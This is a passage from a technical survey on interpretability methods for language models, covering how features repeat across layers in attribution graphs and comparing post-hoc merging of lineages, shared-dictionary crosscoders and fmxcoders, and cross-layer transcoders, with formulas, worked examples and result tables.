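Repeats also make experiments harder to interpret. To check whether a concept matters, researchers suppress its features and see how the output changes. If seven layers contribute equally and in parallel, suppressing one copy removes only a seventh of the concept, so the output may barely change and the concept could look unimportant. Ameisen and colleagues usually suppress whole supernodes for a similar reason. They treat each feature as only part of a mechanism, and they find that how strongly they need to intervene depends partly on how many features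 a supernode contains.

### Other causes of large graphs

Removing every repeated feature would still leave a large circuit. Ameisen and colleagues built most of their graphs with cross-layer transcoders, which already collapse amplification chains, yet a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

One reason is *feature splitting*, in which a dictionary divides one concept into several narrower features. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes as "DAG", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature active on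 all of them. They found only features that covered some of the prompts, and these became narrower as the dictionary got larger.

Feature splitting and repetition across layers multiply the number of nodes in a circuit. If a concept splits into three features in each of seven layers, it takes up 21 nodes. Merging across layers would leave three nodes, merging within each layer would leave seven, and doing both would leave one.

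Some of this fine detail may not be an artefact. The joint report gives the example of rhymes for "bent", where models have features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", along with features for "-ent" itself. It leaves open whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split up a single one. Features that nearly duplicate single MLP neurons are also common in attribution graphs. For one transcoder on Qwen 3 14B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that these features made up 63% of the nodes in the middle layers and 53% in the late layers. A graph with many such nodes is large partly because the MLP itself uses many neurons.

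### How many nodes are repeats?

No published study appears to have measured what share of the nodes in attribution graphs are repeats from other layers. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports that graphs quickly grow to hundreds of nodes and that their redundancy comes "in part" from similar features in several layers, but it doesn't quantify that part.

The closest thing to a count comes from an attempt to automate the grouping of features into supernodes, a job that can take a researcher one to two hours per graph. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used per-layer transcoders on Gemma 2 2B and had a language model, GPT-5 mini, describe every feature in a pruned graph from the text that activates it. The language model then sorted the 50 most influential features into named groups, added the rest in batches, and finally merged equivalent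 groups and dropped irrelevant ones. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated by hand, the results were:

| Features considered | Features grouped | Groups | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 26.9 | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Top 100 | 48.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Top 200 | 88.5 | 8.1 | 11.6 |
| All | 207.5 | 8.3 | 26.4 |
| Human annotation | 33.7 | 6.6 | 4.9 |

Between the first row and the fourth, the number of grouped features grows almost eightfold, while the number of groups hardly changes. Having hundreds of features for about eight concepts looks like heavy repetition, but it partly results from the instructions Patel and colleagues gave the language model. They told it that less influential features rarely bring in new concepts and that it should seldom create new groups for them.

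Graphs at this level of pruning have about 585 features. Replacing each group with one node would leave about 386, a reduction of roughly a third. This is not an estimate of the share of features that are repeats, which could be lower or higher. The method ignores each feature's layer and token position, so some groups may overstate repetition by including features that split within one layer, or related concepts such as several neighbouring southern states. The share could also be higher than a third, because the instructions exclude most features for punctuation and grammar, which may repeat across layers too.

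Matching features between dictionaries gives estimates above and below that third. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* found a turnover of more than half the features at each layer, and 80% in later layers. If half of all features ended at each layer, they would last two layers on average, and half of the nodes would be repeats. At 80%, they would last 1.25 layers, and a fifth of the nodes would be repeats. But these figures weight every feature in the dictionary equally, whereas a graph contains only the features active on one prompt, and pruning favours the influential ones. The strict standard for a match probably also makes features look shorter-lived than they are.

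## Can repeated features be merged after training?

The most direct remedy for repeated features is to merge the copies in the finished graph, which leaves the dictionaries unchanged and needs no new training. Researchers link each feature to its closest counterpart in the previous layer, join the links into *lineages* (sets of features in successive layers that they take to be copies of one another), and draw each lineage as one node. The seven Copenhagen features in the earlier example would become a single node. But a lineage can drift from one concept to another, and merging can add paths and loops that the original graph didn't have.

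### Linking features into lineages

The search for the closest decoder vector that Laptev and colleagues ran on SAEs works for transcoders too. If every decoder vector has length 1, the match for feature $i$ in layer $l$ is the feature in layer $l-1$ with the highest cosine similarity:

$$\text{match}(i) = \arg\max_k \left( d_i^{(l)} \cdot d_k^{(l-1)} \right).$$

This uses only the trained weights. The main alternative, co-activation, links features that tend to be active on the same tokens, but measuring it requires a lot of text.

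Co-activation can link different concepts that often appear together, such as Copenhagen and Denmark. Matching features by decoder similarity can also produce false links, because features with the same output may respond to different inputs. For example, a "Texas" feature that responds to "Dallas" and one that responds to "Houston" may have the same decoder vector, and this method ignores their encoder vectors. Requiring both kinds of similarity would rule out many false links but would also miss more real copies.

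Decoder matches carry some causal information. Laptev and colleagues tested this by removing a feature's match from the model's activations. The feature switched off much more often when they removed the closest match than when they removed one chosen at random from the five closest. Removing a single match had less effect if the feature also had active matches in other parts of the layer, such as the MLP output. In those cases, the previous layer's copy only partly explains why the later feature is active.

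Because feature directions drift with depth, Laptev and colleagues match features between neighbouring layers and then chain the matches, instead of matching distant layers directly. Small changes can add up along the chain. Suppose every pair of neighbouring copies has a cosine similarity of 0.9. If each change is at right angles to everything before it, the similarity between the first and last copies is multiplied by 0.9 with each link. If the direction instead keeps turning in the same plane, by about 26 degrees per link, the similarity falls much faster.

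| Links between two copies | Similarity if changes are at right angles | Similarity if direction turns in one plane |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.66 | −0.23 |
| 6 | 0.53 | −0.91 |

Seven copies have six links between them, so the first and last could point in nearly opposite directions even if each copy resembles the next. One of Laptev and colleagues' graphs, for scientific concepts, starts from a layer-24 feature and includes features labelled as particle physics, general terminology about study results, and attending to the word "paint". Requiring each copy to resemble the first one as well would limit the drift, but it would also split some genuine lineages.

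The chance of a wrong link also grows with the length of the lineage. If each link independently has a 95% chance of being right, the six links joining seven copies have a 74% chance of all being right.

Lineages can also branch, because Laptev and colleagues let several features share one match in the layer before. If "Texas cities" and "Texas law" in layer 6 both match a general "Texas" feature in layer 5, merging all linked features puts the three into one node. This removes the distinction between the two layer 6 features as well as the repetition across layers. Matching features one to one would prevent this, but it would give every feature a partner, including features that the layer has newly computed. Researchers would therefore need a similarity cut-off to reject weak matches, and Laptev and colleagues found that what counts as high similarity depends on the layer.

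### Giving the merged node its edges

Once several nodes become one, their edges have to be combined. Ameisen and colleagues have a formula for this, which they use for supernodes. A lineage is a supernode whose members come from successive layers, though supernodes in general can also group features from one layer or from several token positions. In simplified notation, the edge from supernode $S$ to supernode $T$ is

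$$E_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{j \in T} f_j \, r_j}{\sum_{j \in T} f_j}, \qquad r_j = \sum_{i \in S} a_{ji}.$$

Here $i$ is a node in the source group and $j$ is a node in the target group. The most natural reading of $a_{ji}$ is the share of node $j$'s total input that comes from node $i$, with a minus sign if the effect is negative, so $r_j$ is the share that comes from the whole source group. The weight $f_j$, which Ameisen and colleagues call "frac_external", is then the share of $j$'s input that comes from outside its own supernode. The formula averages $r_j$ over the target nodes, giving less weight to nodes that get most of their input from their own supernode.

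Suppose a "Copenhagen" supernode feeds a "Denmark" supernode with two nodes:

| Target node | Input from Copenhagen | Input from the other Denmark node | Input from error nodes | Weight $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, early layer | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Denmark, later layer | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The edge from Copenhagen to Denmark is (1.0 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) / (1.0 + 0.4), or about 0.66. A plain average would give 0.55. The formula puts more weight on the early node because all of that node's input comes from outside the group.

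This works well for a simple amplification chain. If each later copy gets all its input from the copy before it, the later copies have zero weight and the merged node has the same inputs as the first copy, which is correct for a chain that only passes a signal along.

Merging works less well when the copies are separate computations. Suppose a layer-4 "Texas" feature gets all its input from "Dallas", a layer-9 "Texas" feature gets all its input from "Houston", and "say Austin" reads only the layer-9 feature. Both "Texas" features have a weight of 1, so the merged node gets half its input from each city. The graph then shows "Dallas" supplying half the input to "say Austin", when it supplied none. Weighting each copy by its influence on the output would fix this example, because the layer-4 feature has no influence on "say Austin". But the merged node's inputs would then depend on which output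 is being studied.

Merging can also hide a gap in a chain of features. If the fourth of seven Copenhagen features is missing, merging the other six into one node creates a continuous path from the token to the output. That path may well be correct, but the graph contains no measured connection across the gap.

### Edges that cancel

Two copies can also have opposite effects on the same target. For example, an early Copenhagen feature might supply +0.40 of the input to "say Copenhagen", while a later one supplies −0.35 because the model is suppressing a word that has already appeared. Summing them gives a merged edge of only +0.05, which pruning may remove. Summing their absolute values gives 0.75, which makes the connection look strong but hides its direction. Either way, the merged graph doesn't show that the copies have opposite effects.

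Ameisen and colleagues try to avoid this by grouping nodes that promote each other and affect later nodes with the same sign. The same-sign condition can be hard to meet for a whole lineage, since two copies may affect one later node with the same sign and another with opposite signs.

Opposite effects seem to be common in groups formed without checking for them. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) grouped individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using questions about state capitals. With three standard clustering methods, between 10% and 22% of neuron pairs within the same cluster had opposite effects on every output the team measured.

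Their own method compares two neurons by the input tokens that activate them and by the outputs they promote. It sets negative similarities to zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two scores, so a pair scores zero if either similarity is zero or negative. A pair with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of −0.6 scores zero, whereas a plain average would give 0.15. The method reduced the share of opposing pairs to 0.1% or less.

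The resulting clusters were still not very distinct. Their silhouette scores were 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64, on a scale from −1 to 1 where higher scores mean more compact and better separated clusters. The team also had to choose the number of clusters by hand. Results for neurons may not carry over to transcoder features, but they suggest that a grouping method has to check output effects explicitly.

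### Merging can create a loop

The Copenhagen graph raises a different problem, because its Copenhagen and Denmark features activate each other in turn. Consider a simplified version in which each node gets all its input from the one before:

$$\text{token} \to C_1 \to D_1 \to C_2 \to D_2 \to \text{logit}$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ are Copenhagen features, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ are Denmark features. Each has a weight of 1 in the supernode formula, because none gets input from its own group. After merging, the Copenhagen node gets half its input from the token and half from the Denmark node, and the Denmark node gets all its input from the Copenhagen node. This creates a loop, which no attribution graph has before merging.

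Originally, one five-step path led from the token to the logit. Now infinitely many do, because a path can go round the loop any number of times.

| Steps from token to logit | Strength in original graph | Strength in merged graph |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 9 or more | 0 | 0.125 |

After merging, the average path length is still five steps, so by this measure the graph is no simpler. But only a quarter of the influence now travels along five-step paths. Half takes a three-step path that skips the second round of Copenhagen and Denmark features, and the remaining quarter takes longer paths with extra rounds that never took place in the model.

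Influence becomes harder to interpret too. In the original graph, the sum $A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$ stops after $A^5$, and all four features have an influence of 1 on the logit. In the merged graph the sum never stops, although it still converges because each trip round the loop halves the strength. The Copenhagen node's influence is

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots = 2,$$

and so is the Denmark node's. An influence of 2 can't be a share of the logit's input. It counts how many times the signal passes through the node on its way to the output. The Copenhagen node also has an influence of 1 on itself, where every feature in the original graph had zero.

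Longer chains make this worse. With $N$ rounds, the token supplies only $1/N$ of the merged Copenhagen node's input, and the node's influence rises to $N$. At some point pruning might remove the weak edge from the token. If the software then rescales the remaining inputs to sum to 1, Copenhagen gets all its input from Denmark and Denmark gets all its input from Copenhagen. For these two nodes,

$$I - A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

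The determinant of this matrix is zero, so the inverse in the influence formula doesn't exist. The sum grows without limit, because nothing weakens the signal as it goes round.

One way to remove the loop is to merge all of it into a single "Copenhagen and Denmark" node, but this also removes the inference from the city to the country, which answers the prompt. The other option is to leave some copies separate. Merging one group is safe only if no path leaves the group and later returns to it. Two copies in neighbouring layers always meet this condition, because there are no transcoder features between them. If there are three copies in layers 5, 6 and 7, merging them creates a loop whenever another layer-6 feature takes input from the layer-5 copy and feeds the layer-7 copy.

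Merges that are safe individually can create a loop when combined. Suppose "Texas" and "southern state" both have copies in layers 5 and 6, and each layer-5 copy feeds the other concept's layer-6 copy. Merging either pair alone is harmless, but after merging both, each concept feeds the other. Software would therefore have to check for loops again after every merge. Since even pruned graphs can have tens of thousands of edges, it would probably also need to ignore weak edges, or few long lineages could be merged completely.

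### Automatic grouping in practice

Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors and by the graph's adjacency matrix, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed. The right grouping depended on the claim they wanted to make. On some prompts it mattered which text activated the features, and on others it mattered what they promoted or which nodes they connected to.

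So they grouped features by hand, somewhat loosely. For example, their Michael Jordan supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. They did not measure how coherent their groups were, and they acknowledge that manual grouping "likely loses information".

Birardi (2025) tried to automate the work in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*. A language model suggests concepts relevant to a prompt, such as "Texas" or "capital", and writes short test prompts about them. The method records how each feature responds to these prompts, then applies fixed rules to decide whether the feature detects a concept, marks a relationship or promotes a particular word. It groups features with the same role and label into a supernode.

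Birardi tested this on five prompts with Gemma-2-2B and compared the resulting subgraphs with the full graphs:

| Mean over five prompts | Full graph | Grouped subgraph |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Replacement score | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The subgraphs had 30 to 50 supernodes, compared with more than 600 features in the full graphs. The scores depend on which features the method keeps, because every omitted feature counts as an error. They don't measure whether the method grouped the remaining features sensibly.

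Birardi checked how often the features in a group peaked on the same token. The consistency was 0.425, against 0.183 for groups based on cosine similarity. Some of that advantage comes from the method using peak tokens to assign features to groups. The test prompts were in English, and the method failed on a French version of one of them. Birardi also used cross-layer transcoders, which already absorb many repeats, so the results provide little evidence about merging per-layer copies.

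Two studies from 2026 used per-layer transcoders. Patel and colleagues had a language model group features by their written descriptions, then tested whether the groups had a clear common meaning. Another model read a summary of one group and had to pick the group's member out of ten features. It succeeded 81% of the time for automatic groups made from the 50 most influential features, 67% for groups made by people and 22% for random groups. For 97 of 100 questions that required first identifying a state or country, the method found a group for that step. Suppressing the group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling the group's activation raised that probability.

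These results show that the groups are coherent and affect the output, but not that the features in a group do the same job. The method also ignores each feature's layer, token position and connections. On arithmetic prompts, where other researchers had already worked out much of the mechanism, Patel and colleagues found their labels too coarse to capture it.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* groups features by hand according to their shared meaning. It also uses an automatic rule to find features that represent a word the model is planning to output. Under this rule, a feature must be active at the last token of the prompt. It must also either promote the planned word (or its first part) or have that word in at least five of its ten top-activating texts. The rule finds mostly the same features as a manual search.

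However, for a prompt that leads to "accountant", it selects both the "accountant" features and the "say 'acc'" features that they activate. Selecting both is useful for an experiment that suppresses the whole plan at once, but merging nodes by the same rule would hide the step from the concept to the word.

None of these grouping methods builds lineages layer by layer, so they don't directly test the procedure described above. They suggest that shared meaning is enough to summarize a graph readably, but not to decide which nodes are copies.

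### Undoing a merge

The main advantage of merging after training is that researchers can undo it, because the original nodes and edges are still there and the merged graph is only one way of displaying them. According to the circuit-tracer library's documentation, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, users can group nodes in the interface by holding a key and clicking on them, and can ungroup them just as easily.

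A researcher could therefore read the merged graph first, then expand any node that has a path back to itself or whose copies have different inputs or opposite effects. The researcher could also test the copies separately. If suppressing the layer-5 "Texas" feature changes the answer differently than suppressing the layer-9 one, the two should probably stay separate.

Ungrouping can only restore what was in the graph before the merge, so the order of pruning and merging matters. When several weak copies share one concept, pruning may remove all of them before they can be merged. Patel and colleagues prune first, and for one of their 100 questions the pruned graph had no features left for the intermediate step. Merging first would protect such concepts but requires building lineages in a graph about ten times larger.

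Merging also does not reduce the computation needed for the earlier stages, because researchers still have to train a dictionary for every layer and calculate the edges of every copy. Any feature that a dictionary failed to learn is still missing after merging.

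## Can one shared dictionary cover every layer?

Researchers can train one dictionary on many layers at once to try to avoid duplicate features, rather than merging them after training. The "Texas" feature would then have a single index wherever it occurs. Before training, they have to decide what makes a feature in layer 5 the same as one in layer 12. The criterion can be that both have the same direction in the residual stream, or that both are active on the same tokens, whatever their directions.

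### One direction for all layers

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, identified features by their direction. They pooled the outputs of every layer of BERT, a 12-layer language model, and learned one set of directions for the whole pool. To see where a feature belongs in the model, they averaged its 1,000 largest activations at each layer. These averages changed smoothly with depth. Features that were strong early faded gradually, and features that were strong late built up over several layers.

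One feature responds to the word "left". In layer 0, its strongest activations are for several senses of the word. In layer 2, most are for the verb meaning "departed", and by layer 4 all are. At layer 4, this feature's activation alone separates the verb from other uses of "left" with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%. A BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech scores 96.3%.

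Another feature shows the risk of relying on direction. In layer 8 it responds to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)", but in layers 4 and 6 it also responds to brackets and numbers unrelated to units. A graph with one node for this direction would hide the step from brackets and numbers to unit conversion.

A *multi-layer SAE* applies the same idea with an autoencoder. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues introduced it in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. They treat the residual stream at each layer as a separate training example, so each token in a 24-layer model gives 24 examples, which all go through the same encoder and decoder. Training takes about as much compute as training a separate SAE for each layer on the same text, and the reconstructions are about as good.

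The team expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on in later ones. Across 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers. But on a single token, a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer could differ from token to token. For example, a "Texas" feature might be active only at layer 5 on one token and only at layer 9 on another.

To measure this, Lawson and colleagues calculated the variance of the layer numbers at which a feature is active. In the "Texas" example, the layer numbers 5 and 9 have a variance of 4 over the two tokens, but zero on each token. In the real models, the average variance of one feature over all tokens was 54% to 88% of the variance for all features together, so features ranged widely over the layers. The variance on a single token was only about 1% to 10% of a feature's variance over all tokens.

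That last figure is less decisive than it looks, because the low percentages would also fit features that last for five layers at a time. If activity is spread evenly over 24 layers, the variance for all features together is about 48, and a feature with 70% of that has a variance of about 34. On one token, a feature equally active at five neighbouring layers has a variance of 2, which is 6% of 34. Better evidence comes from a plot of one example prompt, where a far larger share of the features were active at only one layer than over the whole sample.

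An attribution graph also covers only one prompt, so a shared index removes few nodes if few features are active at several layers on the same token. The concept may still persist, with a different feature representing it as its direction drifts. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this drift with a *tuned lens*, a learned map from each layer's residual stream to that of the last layer. The spread over layers on single tokens rose somewhat, and the spread over all tokens fell to around 40%, but the main pattern remained.

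*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) describes a design in which a small network, called a router, picks one layer's residual stream and passes only that to a shared SAE. This rules out repeats across layers, but the features describe only the layer the router picked.

### One activation for all layers

A crosscoder lets a feature's direction change from layer to layer, since each layer has its own decoder. Its encoder adds up contributions from all the layers. If $a^l(x)$ is the activation vector at layer $l$ for token $x$, Lindsey and colleagues define the feature activations $f(x)$ and the reconstructions $\hat a^l(x)$ as

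$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}\, a^l(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^l(x) = W^l_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^l_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training minimises

$$\sum_l \|a^l(x) - \hat a^l(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_l \|W^l_{\text{dec},i}\|,$$

where $W^l_{\text{dec},i}$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ at layer $l$. Including the decoder lengths in the penalty stops the crosscoder from lowering it with tiny activations and very long decoder vectors. Adding up the lengths over layers makes the loss comparable to the total loss of separate SAEs, although other ways of combining them would change how easily features specific to one layer emerge.

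Suppose "Texas" has an activation of 2 and a decoder length of 1 at each of five layers. Its penalty is 2 × 5 × λ = 10λ. Five separate SAE features with the same activation and length also have a total penalty of 10λ. Sharing the feature therefore doesn't reduce the penalty, but it means "Texas" takes up one place in the dictionary instead of five.

The drawback is that a feature has the same profile over layers on every token. Its strength at a layer is its activation times its decoder length there, so only the overall scale can change between tokens. Suppose that half the time the token is "Texas" itself, and the concept has strength 4 from the first layer on. The other half of the time, the model infers "Texas" from "Dallas" at layer 9, so the strength is 0 before that layer and 4 from then on. At layer 5, the true strengths are 4 and 0. If the feature has the same activation in both cases,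 its best reconstruction at layer 5 is a strength of 2, which is wrong both times. The crosscoder can avoid this error by learning two "Texas" features, one for each case, but this brings back some of the repetition.

Lawson and colleagues began with a similar design, which joined the activations from all layers into one long vector, but dropped it because a single set of feature activations can't show how a feature's activity changes across layers on a particular token. They also doubted that encoding all layers together makes sense, because attention changes what a token position contains. Early layers mostly represent the token and its position, while later layers can represent complex properties of the surrounding text.

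### Why the encoder doesn't show where a feature began

The crosscoder defined above is *acausal*, meaning that its features read from every layer and help to reconstruct every layer. Suppose layer 4 writes "Texas" and the vector stays in the residual stream. The encoder could read it at layer 12 and use the result to reconstruct layer 4. An encoder that read it at layer 4 would give the same activation and reconstructions. The training loss would be the same in both cases, so the encoder weights don't show where the model computed "Texas".

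This is a serious problem for circuits. If both "Dallas" and "Texas" read from all 18 layers, neither comes before the other, and a graph of their effects has no natural direction. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also describe causal variants:

| Variant | Each feature reads from | Each feature helps to reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All layers | All layers |
| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones |
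| Strictly causal | One layer | Only what the model computes after that point |

The cross-layer transcoder is the main example of a strictly causal crosscoder. Barez and colleagues use "causal" more broadly, for any crosscoder that doesn't read from layers later than the one it describes.

If a weakly causal "Texas" feature reads from layer 4, the information needed to compute it must already be in the residual stream there. Layer 4 may not have computed the concept, though, because layer 2 could have written it and training could have happened to settle on layer 4 as the place to read it. The encoder's layer is only the latest layer where the information could have first appeared.

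### What sharing saves and what it costs

Lindsey and colleagues compared the acausal crosscoder for their 18-layer model with 18 SAEs, one for each layer. A crosscoder feature takes more computation to train than an SAE feature, because it has an encoder vector and a decoder vector at every layer. A crosscoder with 18,000 features would take about as much computation as 18 SAEs with 18,000 features each, or about 18 times as much as 18 SAEs with 1,000 each.

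With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss than the SAEs. Each of its features took 18 times as much computation, but it used them so much more efficiently that, at large compute budgets, it needed only about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss. The crosscoder could gain this much only if different layers contained a lot of correlated structure, so the result supports the idea that repeated features are common, although it doesn't show that the layers were all performing the same step.

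The crosscoder's advantage was largest when the team counted active features over the whole model, including every copy. By this measure, it gave a far sparser description for a given reconstruction error. This comparison is the most relevant one for circuits, because every active feature is a possible node.

The team also tried to save computation by limiting each feature to a window of $K$ neighbouring layers. The loss changed at a fairly steady rate as $K$ went from 1 to 18, with no obvious best size. If most features lasted about four layers, windows wider than four would have added little. With the same training compute, a crosscoder with windows did about as well as a smaller one that covered all the layers. This fits the team's finding that some features occupy only a few layers while others span most of the model.

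Weakly causal crosscoders needed about three to four times as many features as acausal ones to do equally well. One likely reason is that a feature that reads at layer 6 can't help reconstruct layers 1 to 5. A concept that builds up gradually may therefore need several features that start at different layers, which brings back some of the repetition. The compute they required fell between that of separate SAEs and that of acausal crosscoders. Lindsey and colleagues thought that with faster code for sparse decoders, weakly causal crosscoders might require less compute than the SAEs.

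A shared dictionary can also serve some layers much better than others. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tests a crosscoder with 1,536 features, trained at 17 places in a small story-writing model with 33 million parameters. Reconstructions of the first layer recovered over 90% of the performance the model lost when the experimenters removed all the features there, compared with only 13% for the last layer. This crosscoder had just twice as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, so a larger one might do better.

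The same experiments show that a crosscoder leaves a lot for circuit analysis to explain. When the experimenters kept only the strongest feature at each MLP neuron on each token, just 10% of the recovered performance remained. The neurons were evidently responding to combinations of features, and a list of shared features doesn't show how the MLP combines them.

Crosscoders are now available for fairly large open models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* collection, released in December 2025, includes partial residual-stream crosscoders for every base Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

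### How many layers does a feature depend on?

A crosscoder feature can have long decoder vectors at many layers and still get nearly all its activation from one. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, found that this is usually the case. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight middle layers of four models, and scored each feature's *coherence*:

$$c = \frac{\sum_l s_l}{\max_l s_l}.$$

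The score runs from 1, if only one layer contributes, to 8, if all the layers contribute equally. For *norm coherence*, $s_l$ is the length of the feature's decoder vector at layer $l$. For *functional coherence*, $s_l$ is the average proportional change in the feature's activation when layer $l$'s activations are set to zero at the crosscoder's input.

Suppose a feature has a decoder length of 1 at all eight layers, but gets 80% of its activation from one layer and 20% from another. Its norm coherence is 8, while its functional coherence is (0.8 + 0.2) / 0.8 = 1.25. For a standard crosscoder on Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7, but functional coherence averaged about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that a typical feature depends on one or two layers.

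However, a feature also scores 2 if one layer supplies half of its activation and the other seven supply about 7% each, so an average of 2 doesn't have to mean that features use two layers. A low score isn't always a fault, either. In a weakly causal crosscoder, every feature reads from one layer, so its functional coherence is exactly 1, but it can still replace copies in many later layers.

There are stronger reasons to worry about the quality of the features. Demou and colleagues tested how well the single best feature could identify a category of text, such as a news topic, a language or an occupation, and averaged the F1 scores over six tasks. The standard crosscoder scored 14 to 18 points below per-layer SAEs on three of the four models, and it had the highest reconstruction error on all four.

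This doesn't contradict Lindsey and colleagues' result, because they gave the crosscoder and the SAEs the same total number of features. Demou and colleagues used the same training settings for both, so each SAE presumably had 16,384 features for its one layer, while the crosscoder had 16,384 shared across eight layers.

### Tying the layers together

Demou and colleagues blame two properties of standard crosscoders. A feature's weights at different layers are separate parameters, and the loss doesn't penalise a feature for depending on only one layer. Their modified version, the fmxcoder, changes both.

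The first change is a *low-rank factorisation*, which builds the weights for all features and layers from shared parts. In the simpler of the two forms they tested, each part combines a direction with a pattern over layers, and each feature is a weighted sum of parts. Suppose part A has direction $u$ and pattern (1, 1, 1) over three layers, and part B has direction $v$ and pattern (0, 1, 2). A feature made of two units of A and one of B has the vectors

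$$2u, \qquad 2u + v, \qquad 2u + 2v.$$

Its direction drifts steadily, and changing the amount of B alters layers 2 and 3 together. The main version uses a more flexible form, called a tensor ring, in which the same layer pattern can affect different features differently. For Gemma 2 2B, the tensor ring's encoder has about 300 million parameters, as does a standard crosscoder's, but only 3,072 of the tensor ring's parameters describe the layers, and all 16,384 features share them.

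The second change is *layer masking*. For each token, training zeroes each layer's activations at the encoder's input with 5% probability, but the fmxcoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers. A feature that reads from only one layer stops activating when that layer is masked, which raises the loss.

The table gives the average F1 score for each method, in percent, with the mean squared reconstruction error in brackets:

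| Model | Per-layer SAE | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder without masking | fmxcoder with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | 65.7 (0.53) | 67.6 (0.64) | 78.3 (0.32) | 73.5 (0.33) |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 (0.03) | 47.4 (0.05) | 74.3 (0.03) | 68.1 (0.03) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 (0.22) | 47.0 (0.31) | 78.4 (0.22) | 71.2 (0.23) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 (1.58) | 51.2 (3.29) | 81.9 (2.03) | 73.0 (2.07) |

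Both versions of the fmxcoder beat the standard crosscoder on every model, though on Gemma 2 2B their reconstructions were still worse than those of the SAEs. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

Functional coherence on Pythia-410M doubled to about 4 only when factorisation and masking were combined, and stayed at about 2 with factorisation alone. The fmxcoder with masking also had more features that a language model judged to have a recognisable meaning. On Gemma 2 2B, the number rose from 405 to 3,319. The masked fmxcoder's most coherent features responded to things like verbs of advocacy ("lobbying", "pleaded"), while the least coherent responded to digits or closing brackets.

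### Could masking create apparent sharing?

Masking trains the encoder to read features from several layers, whether or not several layers helped compute them. Suppose the model writes a "Texas" vector of length 4 once and the vector stays unchanged through all eight layers. If the encoder reads it from one layer, masking deletes the feature on 5% of tokens. Each deletion adds a squared error of 16 at each of the eight layers, or 128 in total, so the average error is 6.4 per token. If the encoder reads equally from all eight layers, masking one of them lowers the activation by only an eighth, and the average error is about 1.1 per token.

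Training therefore favours the feature that reads from all eight layers, and its functional coherence is 8 instead of 1, even though the language model hasn't changed. The higher score would correctly reflect that "Texas" is present at eight layers, but it wouldn't be evidence that eight layers build it.

Functional coherence is also close to what masking trains for, since both involve setting a layer's input to zero, so a higher score after masking partly reflects that the training worked as intended. Masking gave slightly worse results on the measures that don't resemble the training. It lowered F1 by 5 to 9 points on every model, and the best F1 scores always came without it, so the better probing results come from the factorisation. The count of meaningful features can't separate the effects of the two changes, because it compares a standard crosscoder with an fmxcoder that has both.

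False sharing could do more harm by merging two different concepts. If masking removes a layer that contains "Texas", the encoder can still predict "Texas" from "Dallas" in an earlier layer. Training rewards this prediction, and the resulting feature could cover both the city and the state. One of the highly coherent features on Gemma 2 2B responds to "Philadelphia", "Pennsylvania", "Maryland" and "Florida". It may represent places in the United States, which is a reasonable concept for a single layer. But a circuit that relied on this feature couldn't show the model's step from a city to its state.

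Demou and colleagues didn't intervene on the language models to test whether a feature that appears at several layers is computed once or repeatedly. One could remove "Texas" from the residual stream at one layer and see whether later layers write it again. If they don't, a "Texas" feature that reads from all eight layers is probably detecting the result of a single computation eight times.

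## How does a cross-layer transcoder remove the repeats?

As the Copenhagen graph showed, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can replace a long chain of copies with features at the first layer. Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and every later layer.

### The encoder, the decoders and the loss

Let $x^\ell$ be the input of the MLP in layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ its output. Ameisen and colleagues compute the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted output $\hat y^\ell$ as

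$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell} a^k.$$

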